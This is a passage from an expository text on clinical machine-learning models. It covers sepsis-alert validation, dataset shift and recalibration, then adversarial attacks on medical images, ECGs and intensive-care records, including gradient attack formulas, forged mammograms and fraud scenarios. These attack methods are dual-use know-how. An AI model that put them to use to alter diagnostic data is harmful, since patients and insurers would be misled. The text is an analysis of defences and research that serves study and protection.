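The drop in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62 occurred at one hospital, with the same model and the same patients, and it is larger than the gap between Epic's own figures and the 2021 validation. A difference in the timing of the predictions counted can therefore easily look like a model failing to work at a new hospital, so anyone comparing a developer's AUROC with a hospital's should check which predictions each counted.

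The most likely reason for the further fall to 0.47 is that the model relied on doctors' actions. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already decided to treat an infection. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that she suspected some of the inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the cut-off was the order for a blood culture, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect sepsis, but only to 0.61 when it was the order for fluids.

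An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. The typical sepsis patient had 79 clinical orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 when doctors first acted. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC had nothing to do with doctors' orders. The rest is evidence that Epic's model depended on them.

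Using the highest score may also have lowered the AUROC. Patients without sepsis seem to have been scored over their whole stay, typically 86 hours, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to reach a high score, which may be why the AUROC was slightly below chance.

In the debate over shortcuts, Lasko and colleagues defended the use of information about who ordered a test and why. Their argument is reasonable for a model that estimates how many patients will die, for instance, but much weaker for a sepsis alert, because the alert may go to the doctor who ordered the test.

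### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection together with failing organs. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and is trained on each hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

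Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had switched to the updated model. They set the threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
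| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these sites. The new version also passed the test that the original had failed in Michigan, as leaving out predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures reduced its AUROC by at most 0.03. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the site.

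Performance varied widely between sites, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. That would explain its higher scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department.

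As with rejected retinal photographs, the accuracy figures leave out some patients, as the last row of the table shows. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed three in ten of the Michigan sepsis cases, and a hospital with a faster laboratory would have excluded fewer.

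False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

The study's definition of sepsis also depended on doctors' actions. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having sepsis. The alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, making the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

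The definition may also mark the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the new model's warnings typically came only 1.9 hours before that point. A warning that late might not change what an attentive doctor does, although the patients in the survey may not have been typical.

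### The alerts that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Nurses had been reporting too many alerts, which *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* attributes to distribution shift.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found the same increase elsewhere. It compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

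Part of that rise could have occurred even if the model was working properly, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The number of patients fell by 35%, and those who remained were sicker on average. Cancellations cannot explain the whole rise, though, because the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. New patients must have triggered many of them.

The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model ranked patients by risk about equally well with and without COVID-19, but raised far more alerts for those who had it. If that is right, the ranking still worked but the alert threshold was no longer appropriate. Switching the alerts off was nevertheless sensible, because nurses cannot use an alert that goes off for a fifth of the hospital's patients, and the prescribed response was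 designed for bacterial sepsis.

### A change of record system

A change of software can harm a model's performance more than a change of patients. Nestor and colleagues studied Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which switched its record software from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. The hospital's records make up MIMIC-III, a public database that many researchers use to develop models. The public version hides the year of treatment to protect patients' privacy, so researchers usually mix all the years before splitting the data into training and test sets. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years and could test models on later patients only.

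They used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003, they trained four kinds of model on all earlier years and tested them on that year. Performance collapsed in 2008, when a new record system changed the codes for heart rate and the other measurements. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045, so a model trained on the old codes received new patients' data as if nobody had measured their heart rate.

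The team then had clinical experts group the 181 items into 68 medical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. The table shows each model's largest drop in AUROC from its first test year.

| Model | Original codes | Grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
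| GRU-D (a similar network designed for missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping the items by hand helped every model, but experts have to repeat the work for every record system. An automatic method that grouped items by their written descriptions helped some models but not others. With retraining on the original codes, only GRU-D began to recover, and that took about two years of new data.

Randomly mixing data from different years hid much of the drop in performance on later years. With the original codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on the mixed data but averaged 0.76 on later years. With the grouped concepts, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on the mixed data and averaged 0.85 on later years.

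### Why the ranking can survive when the probabilities do not

More gradual changes often leave a model's ranking of patients intact but make its probabilities wrong. Nestor and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues, who followed models of acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients nearly as well, but their calibration deteriorated. Gradual improvements in care could explain this, as statins did for the cardiovascular models, because they can lower every patient's risk without changing who is at the highest risk.

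The same can happen when a model moves to another country. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, describes a test of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a British statistical score for the risk of death after surgery, on 360,140 patients in New Zealand. The tool had an excellent AUROC of 0.906, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated for these patients.

Libnanews also reports on an October 2026 study from Nippon Medical School in Japan that used models to predict complications after surgery in 35,702 hospital stays at three hospitals. Complications, which included infection, an unplanned second operation and death, occurred in 10.9% of the stays. The researchers trained and calibrated the models at two hospitals and tested them without adjustment at the third, using each hospital in turn as the test site. One model's AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.817 when it also received data from during and just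 after the operation.

All three hospitals belong to the same university network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a community hospital or in another country. The AUROC at the third hospital does not measure calibration. The extra data improved performance, but they cannot help a surgeon decide whether to operate because they are available only once the operation has begun.

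If the ranking is still good, a hospital can correct the probabilities without rebuilding the model. The usual method, logistic recalibration, replaces each prediction as follows:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. The hospital fits a logistic regression to a group of its own patients whose outcomes it knows, with the model's old log-odds as the only input. If the model is already well calibrated, a is about 0 and b is about 1. The hospital has to estimate only two numbers, so it needs far fewer patients than it would to train a new model.

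The intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose a model was well calibrated in Oregon, where 7.1% of patients had sepsis, and moved unchanged to MetroHealth, where 2.2% did. If sepsis looked the same in both places, the slope would stay at 1 and the intercept would be the difference between the two log-odds:

a = log(0.022/0.978) − log(0.071/0.929) = −1.22

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would then have a corrected risk of about 7%.

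The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. An overfitted model tends to make predictions that are too extreme, so its slope on new patients is below 1. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order and so doesn't change the AUROC. It could not have raised the original Epic model's poor AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan. It might have helped with the surge of alerts in 2020 if the model still ranked patients as well as before, but the hospital would first have had to wait for enough outcomes among patients with a new disease.

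Recalibration also treats all patients with the same score alike. If a model overestimates the risk for surgical patients and underestimates it for cancer patients, adjusting one intercept and one slope can make the average correct while both groups still get the wrong probabilities. If a live alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the record shows a high prediction and no sepsis. Recalibrating on such records would lower the predicted risk for patients like those the alert helped.

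## Tiny engineered changes to diagnostic images

Unlike the hospitals and nurses described so far, the maker of an adversarial example sets out to make a model fail, often with a change too small for a doctor to notice. Computer scientists first studied such images using photographs of everyday objects, and by 2018 they had shown that medical classifiers were just as easy to fool.

### Searching for the worst small change

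An attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, set out the problem like this:

x_adv = the image x′ that maximises L(f(x′), y), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The limit ε (epsilon) applies to each pixel separately. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.02 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attack can change any number of pixels, and most attacks change nearly all of them.

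Nobody can try every permitted image, so attackers use the gradient. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes how the loss depends on the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets lighter. The sign function discards the size of each number and keeps only its sign, so pixels with a positive gradient become lighter by ε and those with a negative gradient become darker by ε.

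The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may miss the worst image. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ₋₁), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel outside the limit back to it. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/10, starting from a random point within the limit. With ε = 0.02, a pixel that began at 0.50 and rose at every step would end at 0.54, but the projection holds it at 0.52. (The name is confusing, because the method climbs the loss. It descends the negative of the loss.)

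### Why a model can resist noise and still fail

Take a very simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The image has 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 0.02, an attacker lightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Each pixel then adds 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 to the score, and the total is:

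50,176 × 0.00002 ≈ 1.0

Now change every pixel by the same 0.02, but toss a coin to decide the direction. Most of the contributions cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√50,176 × 0.00002 = 224 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.0045

If the score is the log-odds of disease and the model initially gives a probability of 40%, the attack raises that probability to 64%. The random change typically moves it by about a tenth of a percentage point. To typically have the same effect as the attack, the noise would have to be 224 times as strong, which is impossible because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A model can therefore pass any realistic noise test and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by no more than the noise did.

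For small enough changes to its input, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. Many researchers think this is the main reason adversarial examples exist.

### Attacks with and without access to the model

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may still be able to submit altered images and observe how the output changes, or can attack a substitute model and hope that the altered images also fool the real one. These attacks all target a finished model. A radiology review, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes them from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the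 training data.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tried both kinds of attack on three networks. One detected diabetic retinopathy that needed referral, one detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. All three used the ResNet-50 architecture and were pretrained on everyday photographs, as was usual at the time. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02. For the black-box version, the team trained a second network of the same architecture, altered images to attack it, and then gave those images to the original network.

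The team also tested adversarial patches, which are clearly visible stickers covering part of the image. A program designs a single patch to maximize the average probability of the wrong label across many images, positions and rotations, so it also works on images the attacker has never seen. As a control, the team used patches made from the real images that the model classified most confidently.

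| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Tiny changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Engineered patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Engineered patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 0% is far worse than guessing and means that the attacker determined every answer. The networks' average confidence was 100% under the white-box attack with tiny changes, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor would have caught none of the errors. The control patches did much less harm, which shows that the engineered pattern matters more than the covered area.

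The black-box results somewhat overstate what an attacker could do, because the attacker knew the model's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker would often know it, since most published medical models used one of a few standard networks. They also judged themselves that the changes were invisible and did not test this on doctors. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Finlayson and a partly different group, brought the subject to a wider readership.

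### Why medical images seemed easier to attack

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same three tasks with smaller changes. With an ε of 1/255, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin lesions. Even an ε of 0.3/255 cut accuracy on chest X-rays from 94% to 0.6%. Attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

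That comparison is not quite fair, because the figure for everyday photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, often out of a thousand, whereas any error will do when there are only two possible diagnoses. A change of 0.3/255 is also less than half a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the altered image would erase the change. The attack would work only with a file format that has finer steps, or if the attacker could feed pixel values directly into the network.

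Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference, assuming it is real. The first is that medical images have fine biological texture over large areas, and the networks' outputs were sensitive to small changes across much of it. But some everyday photographs have just as much texture, so the researchers put more weight on the second explanation, that the networks were larger than the task required. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into many categories, and telling two kinds of X-ray apart requires much simpler patterns. An oversized network can fit the training images with a loss that is low at each image but rises steeply around it. The team plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose far more sharply for medical images than for everyday ones. This suggests that the networks were too large, but training smaller networks on the same images would be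 a more direct test.

### Screening for altered images

The altered medical images were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate altered images from originals, using the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The classifier reached an AUROC above 0.98 against all four attacks they tried, on all three tasks. Another detector, which measured how close an image's output was to the outputs of training images from the same class, did even better. On everyday photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. The detector also worked on attacks that were not used to train it.

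This is probably because the attacks disturbed the whole image. On an unaltered medical image, the network responded mainly to a small area around the disease. After an attack, it responded to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, which made the image easier to distinguish from an unaltered one.

However, these attackers were not trying to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for an image that raises the diagnostic model's loss while keeping the detector's score low. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks confined to the diseased area would be harder to detect. Until someone tests the detectors against an attacker who knows about them, the 0.98 applies only to attackers who don't try to avoid detection.

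Altered images are probably also rare, so most of a detector's alarms would be false, as in screening for a rare disease. If someone had tampered with one image in 10,000, only about one in 100 alarms from a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

A radiologist who reads an image with an invisible change will still reach the right diagnosis and may notice the model's error. A change that misled both the radiologist and the model would be more dangerous. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained generative networks to insert cancer-like tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms with cancer. They did not limit how much each pixel could change, and the edits altered what the images appeared to show.

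The diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.82 and classified 363 of the original test images correctly. The altered versions changed its answer for 251 of them (69%). Removing signs of cancer changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them did so in 209 of 319. Whether these changed answers count as mistakes depends partly on how a mistake is defined. If the forger has convincingly removed a tumour, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the altered image, although it is disastrous for the patient.

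Five breast radiologists then judged whether each image in a mix of real and altered mammograms was genuine. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. The team next showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, with the difference marked, and tested them again on new images. Two of the radiologists improved clearly (from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%), two stayed about the same, and the least experienced did worse (from 44% to 27%). One of the two who improved also recognised fewer genuine images as real (49%, down from 65%).

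The radiologists did not make a diagnosis, so the study does not measure how often the forgeries would have led to a wrong one. They also worked with reduced images of at most 1,728 × 1,408 pixels, while the originals had up to 4,096 × 3,328, and more detail might expose a forgery. However, the two radiologists who read images at both sizes were, if anything, less accurate on the larger ones, and the model also made more errors on the larger forgeries.

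### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train a model on adversarial examples. Training on simulated blur and noise minimises the average loss over random faults. Adversarial training replaces that average with the worst case:

(1/n) Σ (largest value of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)) over all changes δ no larger than ε per pixel)

At each training step, a program attacks the current model, keeps the correct labels on the altered images, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss on them. The attack has to be repeated throughout training because the model keeps changing. With ten gradient steps per attack, training takes about ten times as much computation.

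Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested the method on kidney cancer slides. They trained models on 897 patients from TCGA to tell three subtypes apart and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. Besides a ResNet, they used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and learns which squares to relate to each other. These are the AUROCs under projected gradient descent:

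| ε | ResNet | ResNet, adversarially trained | Transformer | Transformer, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.960 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.906 |

Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUROC by 0.006 on unaltered slides and raised it by 0.503 under the strongest of these attacks. The trade-off was worse for a harder task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart. AUROC on that task fell from 0.782 to 0.754 on unaltered slides and rose from 0.000 to 0.595 under the strongest attack, which is still not much better than guessing.

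The protection also does not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained with adversarial examples made with an ε of 0.0015. When they attacked with an ε of 0.1, projected gradient descent changed the adversarially trained ResNet's prediction for 72% of image tiles, compared with 64% for the ordinary ResNet. A developer has to guess how large an attack to prepare for, and training with a larger ε usually reduces accuracy more.

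It is hard to say whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy. All patients face that loss, whether or not anyone attacks the model. A hospital that expects no attacks would give up correct diagnoses without any benefit, unless the training also helps with ordinary changes in the data.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a network learns two kinds of pattern. Robust features, such as the outline of a kidney, still point to the same class after a small adversarial change. Nonrobust features look like noise to a person, and a tiny change can make them point to a different class.

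To find out whether nonrobust features carry real information, the team built a training set in which nothing else predicted the label. They took images that a network had classified correctly, chose a new class for each at random, altered the image by at most 4/255 per pixel until the network predicted that class, and labelled the image with it. A tile of normal colon tissue might now be labelled "tumour". To a pathologist, the images would look unaltered and the labels would look wrong.

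A new network trained only on these images did much better than guessing on ordinary ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes so that common ones do not dominate, was 59% on colon tissue images (guessing among the nine classes would give 11%) and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%). The invisible patterns were therefore predictive. They could be real signs of disease that people have never learned to see or traces of how someone prepared the images, and this experiment is not enough to determine which.

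Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns. It reduced ordinary accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on five datasets, but improved accuracy on images with simulated faults in four of them.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, clean images | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Colon tissue, simulated faults | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean images | 82.9% | 72.6% |
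| Retinal scans, simulated faults | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The ordinary models got almost every image wrong under attack, while the adversarially trained ones still classified 57–74% correctly.

The gains on faulty images are large, but the ordinary networks had not been trained on simulated faults. Such training takes much less computation than adversarial training and might have closed much of the gap. The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels, and the faults were artificial, so nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to a new hospital or scanner. If it does, adversarial training would be worth considering even where nobody expects an attack.

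### Newer networks and attacks that transfer

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that vision transformers are inherently robust and that pathology products should use them. The transformers did resist attacks much better in the table above. But if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even an ε of 0.0015 is less than half a grey level, so an ordinary image file could not have stored the changes made by any of those attacks. The next ε in the comparison is 0.1, where the transformer did little better than the ResNet, and five kinds of attack changed the transformer's prediction for 55–61% of tiles.

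Most pathology foundation models are now vision transformers, and they are vulnerable to tiny engineered changes. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any tile. They had access to only one foundation model, UNI2-h, and adjusted the pattern to make the model's embeddings of altered tiles as different as possible from the original embeddings. The same pattern reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on six other foundation models. On tumour tiles from TCGA, which were not used to design the pattern, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of two older convolutional networks, one of which fell from 93% to 47% on another dataset.

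If a developer builds ten classifiers on one foundation model, one pattern could therefore disrupt all ten. The changes were much larger than in the 2022 study, though, with an ε of 20, probably out of 255 grey levels. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals on their main dataset, but mention clear visual changes on the TCGA tiles. The pattern scrambles the embeddings without producing any particular diagnosis, so it would suit sabotage better than fraud. Because it is the same on every tile, anyone who averaged many altered tiles would probably see it.

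*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that transfer is even easier. The researchers ran seven attacks on seven standard networks with four medical datasets. Images designed to fool one transformer fooled another 91–93% of the time, and the rate for convolutional networks was 72–82%. Making the changes 16 times as large hardly affected these rates, so the researchers conclude that success depends little on the size of the change.

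A simpler explanation is that the study may have counted errors the networks would have made without any attack. The networks had learned from everyday photographs, and the team did not train them on the medical images before the attack. They had not learned the nine tissue classes in one of the datasets, and guessing among nine classes would be wrong 89% of the time. Counting those errors as successful attacks would give a high success rate that barely depended on ε, which is what the team found. In the studies by Ma and by Ghaffari Laleh, which used trained medical models, larger changes did far more damage. The results of Curl and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about how attacks transfer between clinical models.

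### Motive, access and simpler frauds

The main reason to take the threat seriously is that people could profit from altering images. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they expect insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before they pay. A dermatologist could then alter photographs of harmless moles so that the software approved their removal. A drug company could alter scans so that tumours appeared to shrink during a trial. An insurer could alter photographs of mild retinopathy to avoid paying for surgery.

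Some features of medicine would help an attacker. Hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposure, so an altered image, unlike an altered road sign, does not have to work from many angles and in changing light. An attacker who alters only images of borderline cases is hard to catch, because doctors often disagree about these cases and no expert can say for certain that the model was wrong. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a known weakness may remain for years.

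An attacker who wants to make tiny changes to an image needs access to the digital file after the camera or scanner has produced it and before the model receives it, as well as the model or a good substitute for it. Someone with that much access can usually commit a simpler fraud, such as submitting another patient's image or billing for a more expensive diagnosis than the patient has, which American insurers call upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison for more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, a fraud that did not require fooling a neural network.

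They answer that better checks will block the simple frauds. Retinas, chest X-rays and skin photographs are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could automatically reject an image that belongs to someone else or that it has seen before. An adversarially changed image would pass this check because it would still be identifiable as the patient's. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the insurer relies on the software's answer and that no doctor looks at the image. If a doctor does look, an invisible change to a clear case is likely to make the software obviously disagree with the doctor. The threat is most serious where the software decides alone and money depends on its decision.

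None of these studies reports a real attack on a clinical model. The researchers attacked only models that they had trained or downloaded, and Finlayson and colleagues call their fraud scenarios hypothetical. The absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because doctors could not see a successful attack and few hospitals or insurers check for one.

The cheapest precaution is probably to protect image files from tampering. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the camera or scanner should compute a hash, a short code derived from every pixel, and store it when it takes the image. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the image will no longer match the stored hash. Unlike adversarial training, this does not reduce the model's accuracy. It would not stop someone from sticking an adversarial patch on the camera lens, because the patch would already be in the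 image when the camera computed the hash. It also requires manufacturers, hospitals and insurers to agree on a common system, which may be harder than solving the mathematical problems.

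## Engineered changes to heart tracings and health records

Limiting how much each pixel can change works fairly well for keeping attacks on images hard to see, because people rarely notice faint noise. Such limits work badly for other clinical data. An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows the heart's voltage as a line, and an attacker who moves every point on it slightly up or down produces jagged noise that no heart makes. A health record mixes diagnosis codes, dates and laboratory values. An attacker can raise a sodium result by 1%, but can't change a diagnosis code by a percentage. Researchers who attack such data first have to decide what counts as a small change, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

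### Smoothing an attack on a heart tracing

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The network's design had won a 2017 competition, which used 8,528 recordings from single-lead devices, the kind built into some smartwatches. The network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly. The figures here come from the 2019 preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

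Projected gradient descent, the many-step attack used on images, added small square waves to the tracings. *ECGadv* (2019) also concludes that image attacks do not carry over directly to ECGs. Han's team therefore built smoothness into the search. Let θ be a list of changes, one for each point in time. Before adding θ to the tracing x, the program blurs it by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, using five blurs of different widths:

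x_adv = x + average of the five blurred copies of θ

If θ jumps between +10 and −10 at every step, the blurs reduce it to almost nothing, but they mostly preserve a slow rise and fall. The program adjusts θ to raise the network's loss after blurring, so the search favours changes that blurring doesn't remove. It would be simpler to build the attack first and blur it afterwards, but that would probably remove much of what fooled the network.

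The smoothed attack changed the network's answer for 74% of the test tracings it had classified correctly. For tracings that showed atrial fibrillation, the team aimed for the answer "normal", because a patient with that result might go untreated.

Two doctors, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared altered tracings with their originals. On average, they judged that both tracings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. This is good evidence that the attack did not change the medically important features, although seeing both versions together may have encouraged the doctors to answer "same". Having them diagnose each tracing separately would have been a stricter test.

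The doctors also tried to tell altered tracings from originals. They identified 95% of the tracings altered with the image attack and 62% of the smoothed ones, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing hid most of the alteration, but the claim that cardiologists could not tell the difference is slightly too strong.

The team took one altered tracing, added random noise, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions, so the attack did not depend on one exact tracing. An attack that still works after noise is added might also work with an imperfect sensor. This does not mean that ordinary noise on an unaltered tracing would cause the same errors, since the team started from a tracing already designed to fool the network.

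According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to do this with a real device. Ono and colleagues (2021) examined that difficulty in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* by designing a signal generator that injects altered beats into the sensor's readings. An attacker using this method would need to get hardware close to the patient's sensor, but would not need to edit the file afterwards. In the published version of their study, Han and colleagues advise particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a wrong reading.

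As a partial remedy, they suggest that models also use the coarse features doctors rely on, such as the time between beats. A small change in voltage barely affects these features, so such a model should be harder to fool.

### Sparse changes to intensive-care records

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) aimed to find a model's weak points by attacking it. They trained a neural network on records from the Boston intensive-care database MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each record had 19 vital signs and laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries. The team rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. The network's AUROC was 0.91.

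An attack that slightly changes all 912 entries would say little about which ones matter. Changing many entries at once could also give the patient a disease that the original record did not contain. The team therefore looked for sparse changes, which leave most entries alone, by minimising:

(the model's remaining preference for its original answer) + λ × (sum of the absolute changes to all entries)

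A larger λ penalizes changes more heavily, and after each step the program sets the smallest changes to zero. The attack therefore changes fewer entries, so it usually has to change each one by more.

For more than half of the patients, the attack changed the prediction from survival to death by altering about 3% of the entries (27 of 912), none by more than 0.15. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The attacks tended to alter entries from recent hours more than those from earlier hours.

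Sun and colleagues ranked the measurements by multiplying the largest change at each hour by the share of patients for whom the attack altered that entry, then adding up the results over the 48 hours. Sodium, carbon dioxide in the arterial blood and bicarbonate scored highest when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death. When it changed the prediction from death to survival, creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, scored highest, followed by sodium and lactate. Body temperature ranked at or near the bottom in both cases.

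The team suggests that staff could take extra care over the measurements to which the model is most sensitive, and could use the scores to decide how often to order expensive tests. The first idea is reasonable, since staff should check a sodium result before acting on it if a small error could reverse the prediction. The second is riskier, because the scores describe one model and not what a doctor needs to know about a patient. A high score may also reflect good medicine, since a model that predicts death ought to respond to failing kidneys.

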